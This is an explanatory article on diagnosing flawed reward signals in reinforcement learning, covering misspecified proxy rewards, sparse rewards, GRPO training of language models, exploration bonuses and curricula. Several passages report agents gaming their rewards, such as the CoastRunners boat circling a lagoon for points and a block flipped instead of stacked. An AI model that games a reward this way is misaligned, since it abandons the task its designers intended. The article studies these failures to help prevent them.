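# Diagnosing and repairing a flawed reward signal in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards

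## What a reward tells an agent, and two ways it can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, control robots and, more recently, work through mathematics problems in writing. A designer writes a rule that assigns rewards, and the agent, which is never shown the right moves, searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. The rule can fail in two ways. It can reward behaviour that the designer never wanted, or it can reward the right behaviour so rarely that the agent never finds out what earns a reward.

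### States, actions and returns

For example, a robot might move along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, with a charging dock on D. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, which here is the square it stands on. In each state it takes an action, a step left or a step right, and its policy is the rule for choosing that action. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 when it reaches D and 0 at every other step. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the robot reaches D.

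The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, gamma, between 0 and 1. If gamma is 0.9, a robot that walks straight from A to D collects its reward of 1 on the third step, after two steps of delay, for a return of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A robot that doubles back once and arrives on the fifth step gets 0.66. Without discounting, both would get 1, so the return would not favour the shorter route.

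Learning methods differ in their details, but in all of them the agent tries actions, compares the returns that follow, and shifts its policy towards the actions that led to higher returns.

### When the reward pays for the wrong behaviour

The task metric, or true objective, is what the designer wants, which here is a robot on its dock. In the corridor, the reward and the task metric agree. For most interesting tasks, the designer cannot write down the true objective, so they train the agent on a stand-in called the proxy reward. For example, a traffic engineer who cares about traffic flow might reward average speed and get cars that block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway moves faster.

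That example comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, who also give the formal definition of the fault. Write J(π) for the return that a policy π earns on average under the true reward. Call π_true the policy with the highest J, and π_proxy the policy that earns the most under the proxy. The proxy is misspecified when

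J(π_proxy) < J(π_true).

This definition means that an agent trained perfectly on the proxy would still do worse at the real task than the best achievable policy. Because the definition assumes perfect training, it covers only faults in the reward that a better learning method could not fix.

Even a small bonus can make the corridor's reward misspecified. Suppose the designer tries to help by adding a bonus of 0.2 every time the robot enters B, the first square on the way, and suppose that only reaching the dock ends an episode. Walking straight to the dock now returns 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. Stepping back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.2 on every odd-numbered step, for a discounted return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.05. The best policy under the new reward therefore never reaches the dock, and its true return is 0 instead of the 0.81 available. With a bonus of 0.15, the straight walk returns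 0.96 and the shuttle 0.79, so the reward is not misspecified, though it still differs from the true one. The shuttle becomes the better policy once the bonus exceeds 0.19, and few designers would spot by eye that 0.2 is too much.

Reward hacking usually means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the task metric, but the term has more than one definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable only if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. This is much stricter than checking where the best policy ends up, and even the harmless bonus of 0.15 fails it. A robot that wastes three steps before walking to the dock earns 0.70 under the proxy and 0.59 under the true reward. If it switches to shuttling, its proxy return rises to 0.79 and its true return drops to zero. An agent that is still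 learning could make that switch and get stuck. Skalse et al. prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so practically every useful proxy is hackable.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by contrast, defines hacking relative to an existing reference policy, such as typical human driving. An agent trained on a proxy is hacking it when the agent's true reward falls below that of the reference policy. A reward could therefore be misspecified in the formal sense, because its best policy is slightly less than perfect, and still count as safe to optimise because that policy beats current practice. This comparison is arguably more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a policy.

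The best-known real case appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post about the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its loop to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. OpenAI reports that this was also more than a boat can score by completing the course in the normal way. The score therefore fails the formal test, because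 no policy that maximises it runs the race as intended.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the targets in the boat game as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards the finish. By OpenAI's own account, however, its researchers used the game's existing score and added nothing to it. On that account, the mistake was trusting somebody else's measure, so the boat may not support a lesson about shaping. In either case, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a flawed reward can look sound until the agent gets better.

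### When the right reward almost never arrives

A reward can pass the formal test and still be useless for training. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and the reward matches the task metric exactly, paying 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. An agent that guesses will succeed about once in 2^20, or roughly 1,050,000, episodes. Every other episode returns 0, whether the agent got 19 choices right or none, so a method that learns by comparing returns can't learn anything from those episodes. Even after 1,050,000 episodes, there is about a 37 percent chance that the agent has never succeeded. The average number of episodes needed for one success doubles with each added choice, from about a thousand for ten choices to about a billion for thirty.

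A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and nonzero only at success or another rare event. Its opposite, a dense reward, gives informative feedback at most steps.

Language models run into the same trouble when developers train them to reason. In a common arrangement the model answers a problem, and a program called a verifier marks the answer right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). The standard training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same problem and scores each one against the others. The score of answer i, its advantage, is

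A_i = (r_i − mean) / std,

where r_i is the reward of that answer, and mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

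If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction is zero for every answer. The bottom is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined, and standard implementations then set the advantage to zero (*SCOPE-RL*, 2026). Leaving out the division does not help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) uses the undivided version and finds the same "dead zone", in which the model uses computation on a hard problem and learns nothing from it. Many versions of GRPO also include a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), that penalty is the only thing acting on a group with identical rewards, even when the reward measures safety and every answer in the group is unsafe.

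Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, express this effect in one formula. When k answers out of G are right, the GRPO update points from the wrong answers towards the right ones, with a strength proportional to √(k(G − k)) / G. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 when the answers split evenly, 0.33 when only one is right, and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The lack of an update matters little when all are right, because the model can already solve the problem.

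If a model solves a problem with probability p and its answers are independent, all G answers in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, and the reward then gives no learning signal. With a success rate of 1 percent and eight answers per group, this happens in about 92 percent of groups. Sampling 64 answers takes eight times the compute and still leaves about 53 percent of groups without a right answer. If the success rate is zero, no group will contain a right answer, however large it is.

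Real collections of problems are generally less extreme than that, but many groups are still silent. From the recorded solve rates of the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be silent, counting both all-right and all-wrong groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run of Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized language model, on school-level word problems with four answers per problem. About 55 percent of the groups were all wrong and about 14 percent were all right. If the model had solved every problem at its average rate before training, about 25 percent, only 32 percent of groups would have been silent. The actual share was higher because the model tends to solve a given problem nearly always or almost never, and both extremes produce unanimous groups.

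The same experiment gives good evidence that a correct reward can fail simply because it provides too little signal. With groups of four, training raised accuracy from 25.5 percent to only 28.4 percent, averaged over seven runs. With groups of eight, accuracy reached 81.7 percent, but the larger groups also gave the model twice as many answers to learn from, which may explain some of the difference. Nie and colleagues also kept the groups at four and changed only the scoring, giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 regardless of the rest of the group. Accuracy then reached 73.8 percent. The verifier and the problems were the same throughout. These figures come from one model on one set of problems, and the runs with fixed scores varied widely, from 65 to 90 percent. Even the worst of them, though, scored about twice as high as the best group-relative run with groups of four,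 which reached 31 percent. Whether a reward is too sparse to learn from therefore depends partly on the learning method.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports a strong negative correlation (−0.86) across training checkpoints between the share of problems for which the model produced no right answer and the model's relative performance. Some correlation is bound to appear whatever the cause, because a weaker model fails more problems.

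### A small task with both problems in it

DoorKey is a convenient task for studying these failures because it is small enough to follow step by step. It belongs to MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent starts in a room with a key and a locked door, and must pick up the key, unlock the door and reach a green goal square on the other side. Farama's *Door Key*, the official description of the task, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which operates the door) and done. Drop and done have no use here. The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of squares, and the grid comes in four sizes from 5×5 to 16×16.

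The reward on reaching the goal is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed). An agent that uses half of its allowed steps earns 0.55, one that arrives on the last step earns 0.1, and one that runs out of time earns 0. This reward describes the task correctly, since the policy that maximises it is the one that reliably reaches the goal fastest, but it is very sparse. An episode in which the agent finds the key, opens the door and runs out of time one square short of the goal scores the same as an episode spent turning on the spot. Farama calls the task difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is so sparse. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sequence of key, door and goal to illustrate how an agent exploring at random may never receive the reward within a feasible training budget.

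Rewarding progress is the obvious fix for a sparse reward, but it can turn a correct reward into a misspecified one. In the task with 20 choices, an agent told after each choice whether it was right would make at most 20 mistakes before learning the whole sequence, provided the right answers stayed the same from one episode to the next. In DoorKey, a designer might give a reward of 0.1 whenever the door opens. But the agent could then stand in front of the door, opening and closing it, and collect 0.1 every second step. Ten openings would give more reward than reaching the goal ever does, so the agent could get more reward by putting off the goal.

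This is the usual link between the two failures. Krakovna and colleagues list badly designed shaping among the sources of misspecification, and note that extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a special form known as potential-based. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute many cases of reward hacking to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up over an episode, as happened in the corridor with the 0.2 bonus. They describe the common response as a manual loop of writing a reward, training an agent, watching what it does, editing the reward to remove the unwanted incentive, and training again. If the edit only deletes the bonus, the reward becomes sparse again.

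A reward can be misspecified even when it wasn't designed to fix sparsity. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues recount, the designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. The designers had tried to describe the finished outcome, but their reward didn't require the red block to be on the blue one.

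Researchers have proposed five main remedies: keep the reward sparse and help the agent reach it, through better exploration or a curriculum of easier tasks; shape the reward in a way that is guaranteed not to change the best policy; design a dense reward by hand; use human judgements to repair a flawed reward; or have a language model write and revise the reward. Their advocates disagree about how to tell whether a reward is wrong or just can't be learned from, whether giving partial credit makes the reward less correct, and whether automated repair works better than designing rewards by hand.

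## The case for keeping the reward sparse and exploring better

When a correct reward is too rare to learn from, one response is to keep the reward and improve the learning algorithm. A reward given only for success specifies the result and leaves the method open. It is hard to exploit because the agent has to finish the task to get any reward, whereas an agent that is also rewarded for progress might get those extra rewards without finishing. People who take this view think sparsity is a problem for the algorithm's designer to solve. They argue that changing the reward to save training time puts a correct specification at risk.

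Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning, hold that designers should use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should earn a reward only for winning. If it also earned something for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces and lose the game. Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about the task in the agent's initial policy, or in its initial estimates of the return that each state leads to. In the corridor, a designer could start the robot with a high estimate for square B instead of rewarding it with 0.2 for going there. The robot would try B early and correct the estimate, whereas a mistaken bonus would stay in force throughout training.

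Sutton and Barto depart from this advice in one of their own agents, Dyna-Q+. The simpler Dyna-Q builds a model of its environment and practises on imagined steps between real ones. They tested both agents in a maze where a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut, because its model didn't include that path and further practice only confirmed the old route. Dyna-Q+ found it by adding κ√τ to the reward for each imagined action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and κ is a small constant. If κ is 0.01, an action left untried for 100 steps gets an extra 0.1, and one left for 10,000 steps gets an extra 1.

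Designers add this bonus to guide how the agent learns, not because they want it to try neglected actions for their own sake. The reward on real steps stays the same, but the agent acts on estimates that include the bonus. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* generalizes this idea by separating the designer's reward from the agent's. It defines the best reward for the agent as the one that leads it to earn the most of the designer's reward, and the two may differ. On this account, rewarding only the result is a good way to write the designer's reward, but it doesn't settle which reward the agent should train on.

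### Paying for novelty

The extra reward in Dyna-Q+ is an exploration bonus, a payment for trying something unfamiliar. The simplest bonuses rely on counting. The agent keeps a tally N(s) of its visits to each state s, and at each visit it receives

r + β / √N(s),

where r is the task reward and β sets the size of the bonus. With β at 0.1, the first visit to a state adds 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01.

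In DoorKey, an agent that turns on the spot soon uses up the exploration bonus for doing so, and it gets a larger bonus for moving to an unvisited square. Picking up the key and opening the door both put the agent in new states, and opening the door also gives it a new room to visit. While collecting these bonuses, the agent may reach the green square, and from then on it has a task reward to learn from, even though no one designed a reward for picking up the key or opening the door.

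Counting works only if there are few enough states for the agent to meet the same one repeatedly. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so every count would stay at one. Random Network Distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates novelty without counting. It uses two neural networks, each of which turns an observation into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights, and nobody trains it. The predictor network trains on the observations that the agent meets, learning to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared error:

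bonus(s) = ‖predictor(s) − target(s)‖².

The predictor's error is small on familiar observations, because it was trained on them, and usually large on unfamiliar ones. The target's output is arbitrary, but the predictor can learn it because the output for a given observation never changes.

Earlier methods rewarded the agent for failing to predict what it would see next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random static, because it can never predict the next picture. Random Network Distillation avoids part of this problem, since the target's output depends only on the current observation and involves no chance. The protection may be incomplete, because static also keeps producing images that the predictor hasn't seen. Burda and colleagues reported that their agent beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with so few rewards that researchers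 use it as a standard test of exploration. (The method's scores on DoorKey appear later, next to those of automatically repaired rewards.)

An exploration bonus also changes the reward, although usually only temporarily. The agent maximises the sum of task reward and bonus, and early in training the policy with the highest sum may ignore the task. Suppose the designer of the corridor replaces the fixed bonus for entering B, which did harm above 0.19, with β/√N, where N counts visits to B. With β at 1, the bonus falls below 0.19 by the 28th visit, and from then on the robot gets more reward by walking to its dock. With β at 10, that takes about 2,770 visits, a hundred times as many.

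If the bonus never fades, the reward may be misspecified. The bonus can persist by accident, for example when an observation stays unpredictable. It can also fade more slowly when designers divide it by a running measure of its own variability, as they often do to keep its size similar across tasks. In Dyna-Q+, the bonus grows back by design. That makes sense in a maze that might change, but before the shortcut opened, the Dyna-Q+ agent's lead over Dyna-Q narrowed slightly, probably because it kept leaving the best path to test others. A designer can switch the bonus off for the last part of training or convert it into a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

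### Relabelling a failure as a success

Hindsight Experience Replay gets more information out of failed attempts and pays nothing for novelty. It applies to an agent that receives its goal as an input, so that a single policy can pursue many goals. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to point A, and the reward is 1 if the puck ends up there and 0 otherwise. The arm pushes the puck, which stops at point B. The program stores the attempt as it happened:

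- goal A, the arm's movements, puck at B, reward 0.

It then stores a second copy with a different goal:

- goal B, the same movements, puck at B, reward 1.

The second record is accurate, because those movements do take a puck to B. The reward rule is also unchanged, since the puck still has to be at the goal. After many such attempts, the agent has examples of how to get the puck to many different points, even if it has never got it to A. A neural network trained on these examples can often learn how to reach A.

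Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 and tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to push, slide, or pick up and place objects. The reward indicated only whether the arm had completed the task. They found that relabelling was crucial to making training possible, and transferred policies from the simulation to a physical robot.

Relabelling a failure is possible only when its outcome counts as success at some other goal. If a model makes a slip in calculating 17 × 24 and gets 398, its working is not a correct solution to any obvious problem. Failures to follow instructions are easier to relabel, since a reply that breaks one instruction may obey another. *Learning from Failures* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to apply relabelling to language models by rewriting failed interactions into training data, often with the help of an outside model.

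Even where relabelling is possible, it may teach the agent nothing useful. If the arm never touches the puck, the puck stays where it was, and the arm achieves the relabelled goal by doing nothing. A DoorKey agent that never opens the door can use only squares in the first room as relabelled goals. Relabelling also requires a method that can learn from actions the agent chose while pursuing a different goal, but GRPO in its usual form learns from answers that the current model has just given to the current question.

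### Getting more out of a verifier

A verifier gives every wrong answer the same mark, whether the model misunderstood the problem or slipped in the last line. Ren and colleagues try to recover the difference with correction-oriented policy optimisation (CIPO), which lets the model retry its own attempts. In the ordinary part of each training step, the model answers 128 problems eight times each, and GRPO compares the answers to each problem. In the correction part, the program places one of these attempts after the original problem, with a note that it may or may not be correct, and samples eight new answers. The verifier marks these, and GRPO compares them with one another. An attempt with a small slip near the end is easier to correct than one that went wrong at the start, so more of its eight retries should succeed. The model thus gets more information from a near miss without anyone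 having to grade the individual steps.

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 46.8 percent to 59.8 percent with GRPO and to 64.4 percent with CIPO. CIPO generates twice as many answers per step, but this explains little of its advantage over GRPO, which reached 59.7 percent with twice as many problems per step and 61.1 percent with twice as many answers per problem. PRIME, another method that rewards intermediate steps, reached 62.9 percent at its best checkpoint, but its training became unstable.

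When rewards are sparse, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 tries is a more informative measure, because the model has nothing to reinforce on a problem it never solves. On three sets of competition problems, this share averaged 70.3 percent before training, 79.4 percent after the best GRPO run and 85.6 percent after CIPO. Two of the three sets have only 30 problems each, so a few problems noticeably change the average.

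CIPO does change the reward somewhat. It also asks the model to retry some correct attempts, and if the new answer is wrong, the reward is −1 instead of 0. Ren and colleagues call this reward shaping. Without the penalty, average accuracy fell to 57.4 percent, below plain GRPO. CIPO also gives priority to replaying attempts at problems that the model solved between three and six times out of eight, so most of the extra practice goes to problems where the model was already earning the reward fairly often.

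*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) examines training when successes are rare but not absent. If a model solves a problem with probability p and gives N answers, GRPO assigns a positive advantage to a share p(1 − p^(N−1)) of answers and a negative one to a share (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)). When p is 0.1 and N is 8, 10 percent of answers get a positive advantage and 47 percent get a negative one. The other 43 percent get zero advantage because their groups contain no right answer. Sana and colleagues argue that the many negative updates can outweigh the few positive ones and suppress partly useful reasoning.

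Their remedy, hysteretic policy optimisation (HPO), multiplies every negative advantage by a weight α between 0 and 1 and leaves positive ones unchanged. HPO also divides each answer's contribution by the average length of answers in the batch, whereas GRPO divides by the answer's own length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. An adaptive version, A-HPO, sets α to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, limited to between 0.4 and 1. If 10 percent of advantages are positive and 47 percent are negative, the ratio is 0.21, so α is set to the minimum of 0.4. As successes become more common, α rises towards 1.

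The greater number of negative updates is a weaker reason to shrink them than it seems, because each one is also smaller. HPO calculates the advantage as the reward minus the group's average. If one answer in eight is right, it gets +0.875, and the seven wrong answers get −0.125 each, for a total of −0.875. When the answers are equally long, the positive and negative updates therefore already have equal total weight. Shrinking the negative ones favours the successes rather than correcting an imbalance, though it may still be a good idea.

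The experiments suggest that it often is. On TeleLogs, a set of fault-diagnosis problems from 5G networks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average reward of 0.84 under A-HPO and 0.73 under GRPO. The best of the other GRPO variants reached 0.80. With α fixed at 1, which keeps the change in length scaling but gives failures their full weight, the model reached 0.72. With α at 0, which ignores failures altogether, it reached 0.71 and its answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens. A fixed α of 0.6 gave 0.83.

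The results were less consistent on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.54 after 200 steps under A-HPO and 0.40 under GRPO, but both methods reached 0.58 by step 1,000, so A-HPO only made learning faster. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, A-HPO kept an advantage, scoring 0.65 to GRPO's 0.58. The lowest scores came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the four-number puzzles, where GRPO was slightly ahead after 200 steps (0.19 to 0.17) and slightly behind after 1,000 (0.20 to 0.23). Sana and colleagues say that their method helps most when rewards are sparse, but it made little difference here, where successes were rarest, and changing α has no effect on a group with no right answer.

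Nie and colleagues succeeded with the opposite approach, using fixed scores that penalised wrong answers even in groups with no right one. The two results came from different models and tasks, so they don't settle how much weight to give failures. But both support trying to change the learner before rewriting a correct reward.

### Where a better learner is not enough

Searching for novelty becomes slow when a task needs many correct steps. In the task with 20 two-way choices, suppose the agent's state records every choice it has made so far. A novelty bonus then leads it to sequences it hasn't tried. On average it finds the right sequence after about 524,000 episodes, half as many as an agent that guesses would need, but each added choice still doubles that number.

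The same bonus would work very well if the task sent the agent back to the start after every wrong choice. There would be only 21 states, one for each number of correct choices in a row. Each correct choice would lead somewhere new, and an agent following the bonus could find the whole sequence after a few dozen mistakes. The benefit of novelty therefore depends on how many states the agent could reach and whether the unfamiliar ones tend to lie on the way to the goal. For a language model, almost any long answer is new, so novelty alone gives it little guidance.

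In 2016 Reddy and colleagues ran into a related limit when they trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the altitude it had gained, with a penalty for touching the ground. This matched what they wanted, but the glider failed to learn over flights of realistic length. Adding eligibility traces, which pass credit back to earlier actions, did not help. The glider learned best when they rewarded it at every step for the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind, and it then needed only a few hundred flights. The final altitude varied from flight to flight, so the difficulty was probably in working out which of about 150 decisions had produced it. Reddy and colleagues used a simple learning method, and a stronger one might have coped with the original reward.

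None of these methods can help if the sparse reward is wrong. Better exploration would only have helped the block-stacking agent discover its block-flipping trick sooner, and the boat in CoastRunners find its lagoon sooner. Similarly, if a faulty verifier accepts a certain wrong answer, CIPO will reward the model for revising its attempts towards that answer, and HPO will give that success its full weight.

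## The case for a curriculum that brings success within reach

Exploration is slow when success takes many correct steps in a row. A curriculum shortens the search by ordering tasks or starting points so that the agent succeeds early and then moves on to harder versions. In DoorKey, a designer could do this in two ways without changing the reward. They could begin with the 5×5 grid and work up to the 16×16 one, or they could keep the large grid and move the starting point. The agent would start next to the green square with the door already open, then in front of the locked door with the key in hand, and finally at the usual starting point.

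On this view, a correct but sparse reward fails because the agent spends its time on tasks it almost never completes. Like better exploration, temporarily making the task easier avoids the need to reward partial progress.

### Starting at the end

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg and to insert and turn a key in a lock. The arm earned a reward of 1 for finishing and nothing otherwise, and it had to succeed from any feasible position within 40 cm of the goal. Their method, a reverse curriculum, works outwards from the finished state:

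1. Place the arm in one finished position, such as with the ring at the bottom of the peg.
2. Take short runs of 50 random actions from there, and save the positions that the arm passes through as possible starting points.
3. Train the agent from 200 of these positions, along with 100 useful ones from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget them.
4. Keep the starting points from which the agent succeeded between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and go back to step 2 using those.

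As the agent masters the nearest starting positions, they drop out of the list and the random runs spread further from the goal. After training with the same algorithm but with starting points drawn from the whole area, the arm succeeded about 10 percent of the time with the ring and 2 percent with the key, and only when the task was nearly done at the start. With the reverse curriculum, it also learned to succeed from many distant positions.

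Florensa and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for distance from the goal. This made little difference on the ring task but considerably worsened performance on the key task, because distance is a poor guide when the arm has to insert the key at one angle, turn it, push it and turn it back.

Changing where the agent starts also leaves the best policy unchanged, because a policy that is best from every starting point remains best however often the agent begins at each one. But a neural network of limited size may improve from some starting points only by getting worse from others, so it makes sense to finish training on the original task.

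A reverse curriculum would make the task with 20 two-way choices much easier to learn. Suppose the program fills in the first 19 choices correctly and leaves the last to the agent, which then succeeds half the time by guessing. Once the agent has learned the last choice, the program fills in only 18. The agent guesses the 19th, already knows the 20th, and again succeeds half the time. Each stage takes two episodes on average to produce a success. If one success is enough to learn a choice, the agent learns the whole sequence in about 40 episodes. Guessing from the start would take about 1,050,000 episodes on average to succeed once. The agent makes more choices per episode in later stages, for a total of about 420. For N choices the total is N(N + 1), which grows roughly with the square of N instead of doubling with each added choice.

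Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, measured the same change from exponential to quadratic growth on a toy problem in which any wrong action sends the agent back to the start. In the Atari game itself, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game that scored 71,500 and started the agent near the end of it. Whenever at least 20 percent of attempts matched the recording's score from that point on, they moved the starting point earlier. The trained agent played from the beginning and scored 74,500, although training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

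However, someone has to know the first 19 choices to fill them in, and a designer who knows the whole sequence could simply train the agent to copy it. Salimans and Chen reply that an agent trained on the reward can outdo its demonstration. Their agent collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game they hadn't known about. But its play was rather brittle, and its average score fell to about 10,000 when they made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

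### Why a success rate of one half gives the most signal

Florensa and colleagues assumed that an agent learns most from starting points where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues, 2025) works out which success rate gives the strongest signal for a binary reward under GRPO, which scores each answer against the rest of its group.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p and gives a large number of answers. The average reward is p, and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A right answer therefore has an advantage of (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)), and a wrong one has −p / √(p(1 − p)). Right answers make up a share p of the group and wrong ones a share 1 − p, so the average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, is

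[p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] / √(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

When each answer is rewarded with 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the answers succeed, the average absolute advantage in GRPO is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is largest at a success rate of 50 percent, where it equals 1. It falls to 0.6 at 10 or 90 percent, 0.2 at 1 percent, and zero when every answer fails or every answer succeeds. GRPO multiplies each answer's contribution to the update by its advantage, so larger advantages generally produce larger updates.

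Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are also rarest at a success rate of 50 percent. With eight answers per group, on average one group in 256 is all right and one is all wrong, so 99.2 percent of groups contain both right and wrong answers. At a success rate of 10 percent, only 57 percent do.

The average size of the advantage stays at or above 80 percent of its maximum for any success rate between 20 and 80 percent, so a designer doesn't need to hit 50 percent exactly. The version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation also peaks at 50 percent, but its signal falls faster on either side. At a success rate of 10 percent, it is 36 percent of its maximum, compared with 60 percent for the standard version.

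Hübotter and colleagues used this result to choose practice problems from a pool of about 265,000. In one experiment, their program picked only problems on which the model's estimated success rate was between 20 and 60 percent. After each batch, it recorded the actual success rates on those problems, then raised its estimates for all the others if the batch average was above 50 percent and lowered them if it was below. For a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the restriction raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks. Hübotter and colleagues think the restriction helps mainly when the pool is badly matched to the model's ability.

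The derivation is about the size of the updates. A large update can still push the model towards behavior that helps little on the real task, so only experiments can establish whether the model learns the most from problems of medium difficulty.

### Adjusting how much of the solution the model sees

Selecting problems by difficulty leaves out those the model never solves, so the model learns nothing from them. Beliaev's method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, makes these problems solvable by giving the model the opening part of a reference solution, called a prefix, to complete. This is a reverse curriculum for written solutions, since a longer prefix starts the model closer to the end. The training updates exclude the words of the prefix, so the model learns only from its own continuations.

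As the model improves, a prefix that once gave a 50 percent success rate makes the problems too easy, so the program keeps adjusting the prefix's length. Before training, it tries several lengths on 512 problems to find the one at which the model succeeds about half the time. Every ten training steps, it compares the recent success rate with 50 percent and uses its last two settings to estimate how much to change the length. For example, if lengthening the prefix from 50 to 53 percent of the solution raised the success rate from 40 to 46 percent, another 2 points of length should raise the success rate to 50 percent. Harder problems get up to 15 points more of the solution than this shared length, and easier ones get up to 15 points less. During the last fifth of training, the program gradually lowers a cap on the length to zero, so that the model finishes by practising on whole problems.

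Beliaev trained models on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems and tested them without prefixes on 1,000 others of the same difficulty. Qwen3-1.7B solved 22.8 percent of the test problems before training, 30.1 percent after plain GRPO and 48.2 percent after AdaPrefix-GRPO with the same training compute. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, plain GRPO reached 10.1 percent and AdaPrefix-GRPO 17.2 percent. On the 1,000 test problems, the gain over plain GRPO was larger for the 0.6-billion-parameter model (from 19.6 to 41.8 percent) and smaller for the 4-billion-parameter one (from 54.9 to 64.1 percent). One would expect this pattern if the method works by bringing problems within reach, because the larger model could already solve more of them.

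Simply seeing good solutions does not seem to explain the full benefit, although the reference solutions came from DeepSeek's R1, a much stronger model. When Beliaev first trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate those solutions and then applied plain GRPO, it reached only 33.1 percent. Prefixes with a fixed length for each problem gave 36.2 percent. Dropping the hardest problems from training gave 30.8 percent, barely more than leaving them in, so the benefit came from making those problems solvable rather than from avoiding wasted effort on them.

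He also varied the target success rate. Targets between 37.5 and 62.5 percent gave results within the margin of error of one another, while targets of 12.5 and 87.5 percent gave 41.9 and 43.8 percent accuracy, respectively. These results match the broad peak in the derivation, although he ran each of these variants only once.

The model also got better at whole problems while it was still practising with prefixes. Without the final phase, which removes the prefixes, it achieved most of the full gain, reaching 44.8 percent unaided. After the complete procedure, it solved about 17 percent of the training problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts at the start. It probably had a small chance of solving some of those from the beginning, since a model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem fails 16 times in a row 44 percent of the time.

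These are large gains for a small change to the training setup, and the comparisons rule out the most obvious alternative explanations. But the results come from one independent researcher who hasn't released his training code or detailed data, and he tested the method only on mathematics. His compute figures also leave out the initial search for the right prefix length, which he treats as needed only once for each model.

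### When harder problems stop helping

In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested whether a model should keep training on problems of medium difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small language model, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The model answered each problem eight times, and the problem affected training only if the number of correct answers fell within a chosen range.

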